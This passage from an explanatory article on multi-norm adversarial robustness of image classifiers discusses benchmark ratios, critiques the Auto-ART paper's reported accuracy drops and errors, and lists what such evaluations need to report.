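| Worst case, 2nd | LPIPS | 3.04 | 5,823.00 |
| Worst case, 3rd | no attack, only random changes | 2.47 | 1.75 |

The average results are fairly encouraging. The second-place network was trained only against ℓ2 perturbations, but its synthetic training images may explain part of its success.

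Dai and colleagues conclude that every network does worse than random guessing in the worst case. A classifier that answered "cat" for every picture would be right on exactly 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set under any attack. Since no specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, this classifier's ratio would be at least 10 under every attack, three times the best ratio in the worst-case ranking. This shows why the worst-case ratio shouldn't be the only basis for choosing a network.

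Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. The best average ratio on elastic attacks was 38.48, from an ℓ∞-trained network that ranked seventh overall, and the best on StAdv was 50.35. A union of norms doesn't test for this weakness, because moving the picture even slightly can change many pixel values by far more than the usual limits allow.

The stability constants are harder to interpret because near-ties between specialists probably inflate some of them. Averages of three runs on 10,000 pictures can differ by as little as 0.0033 points. If two attacks have specialists that close, and the tested network's accuracy differs by 16.49 points between those attacks, the constant is 4,947, exactly the value in the fourth row. The 1.75 in the last row is misleadingly low. That network trained against no attack, so its constant depends only on comparisons between unaltered pictures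 and very weak attacks.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether methods commonly used to improve single-norm robustness help against many attacks. Among networks trained against LPIPS changes, the two smaller architectures generally had higher ratios than the two larger ones. Longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case ratio, because the networks became weaker against elastic attacks. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average ratio but made little difference to the worst-case ratio.

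The benchmark's main practical limit is computing time. To reduce it, Dai and colleagues used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, targeted APGD and targeted FAB. They also used a binary search to find the weakest attack that fools the network on each image, which takes at most five tests per attack type instead of 20. They still found the procedure too slow for large networks and ImageNet. As in RobustBench, the results may be unreliable for networks with masked gradients, particularly because the ℓp tests don't include Square Attack.

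### How *Auto-ART* measured its drops

*Auto-ART*, by Abhijit Talluri, reports that accuracy was 12.3 points lower than ℓ∞ accuracy when averaged over several norms, and 23.5 points lower for the worst norm. Other evidence also points to a drop, but the sizes of these drops are uncertain for several reasons.

Talluri's worst case is the lowest accuracy in any one norm, so the union accuracy could be lower still. He also used older attacks outside ℓ∞, with Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool for ℓ2 and EAD for ℓ1. He lists four or five radii per norm, with ℓ∞ radii from 0.01 to 0.3, but doesn't say how he combined them into the two averages. The paper describes a test of five kinds of change, including spatial and semantic ones, but its experimental settings list attacks for only the three norms.

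Talluri's weaker attacks and smaller ℓ1 radii, the largest of which was 10, may explain why the drop is so much smaller than in other tests. Under Croce and Hein's ℓ1 attack with radius 12, the accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' network was 57.5 points below its ℓ∞ accuracy.

The paper also contains errors. Its abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but its results section gives that gap as 11.2 points. Three of the ten ℓ∞ accuracies don't match the networks listed beside them. For example, the paper lists a network by Pang and colleagues at 71.07%, which is the accuracy of a network by Peng and colleagues. RobustBench lists the Pang network at 63.35%. The paper also defines "competitiveness ratio" differently from MultiRobustBench, as a network's average accuracy over the norms divided by its accuracy in its best norm, so the two papers' ratios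 can't be compared.

*Auto-ART* is therefore weak evidence for the size of the drop. Croce and Hein's measurements are better evidence because they used strong attacks at stated radii.

### What to report

An evaluation over several norms can be checked and compared only if it includes:

- **The norms and radii**, for both training and testing. Readers can then tell whether the test covers changes that the network never trained against.
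- **The attacks in each norm**, with their versions, iterations and restarts, any attacks left out and any warnings from the software. Someone running AutoAttack's two APGD attacks shouldn't call the result an AutoAttack score.
- **The number of pictures and how the evaluator chose them**, using the same pictures in every norm. At an accuracy near 60%, the standard error from sampling is about 0.5 points with 10,000 pictures, 1.6 points with 1,000 and 7 points with 50. In a RobustBench demonstration on 50 pictures, a shortened attack left a network with 52% accuracy, although the full attack on the whole test set leaves it with 59.53%.
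- **The accuracy on unaltered pictures and in each norm**, with every norm's attack run on the full set.
- **The union accuracy**, counted picture by picture. An average over norms can appear as well, but under its own name.

A complete result for an invented network could fit in two sentences: "We ran AutoAttack's two APGD attacks with their standard settings in each norm on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The network classified 830 correctly without an attack, 450 under ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, 670 under ℓ2 changes of 0.5, 480 under ℓ1 changes of 12, and 420 in all three of these attacked cases."
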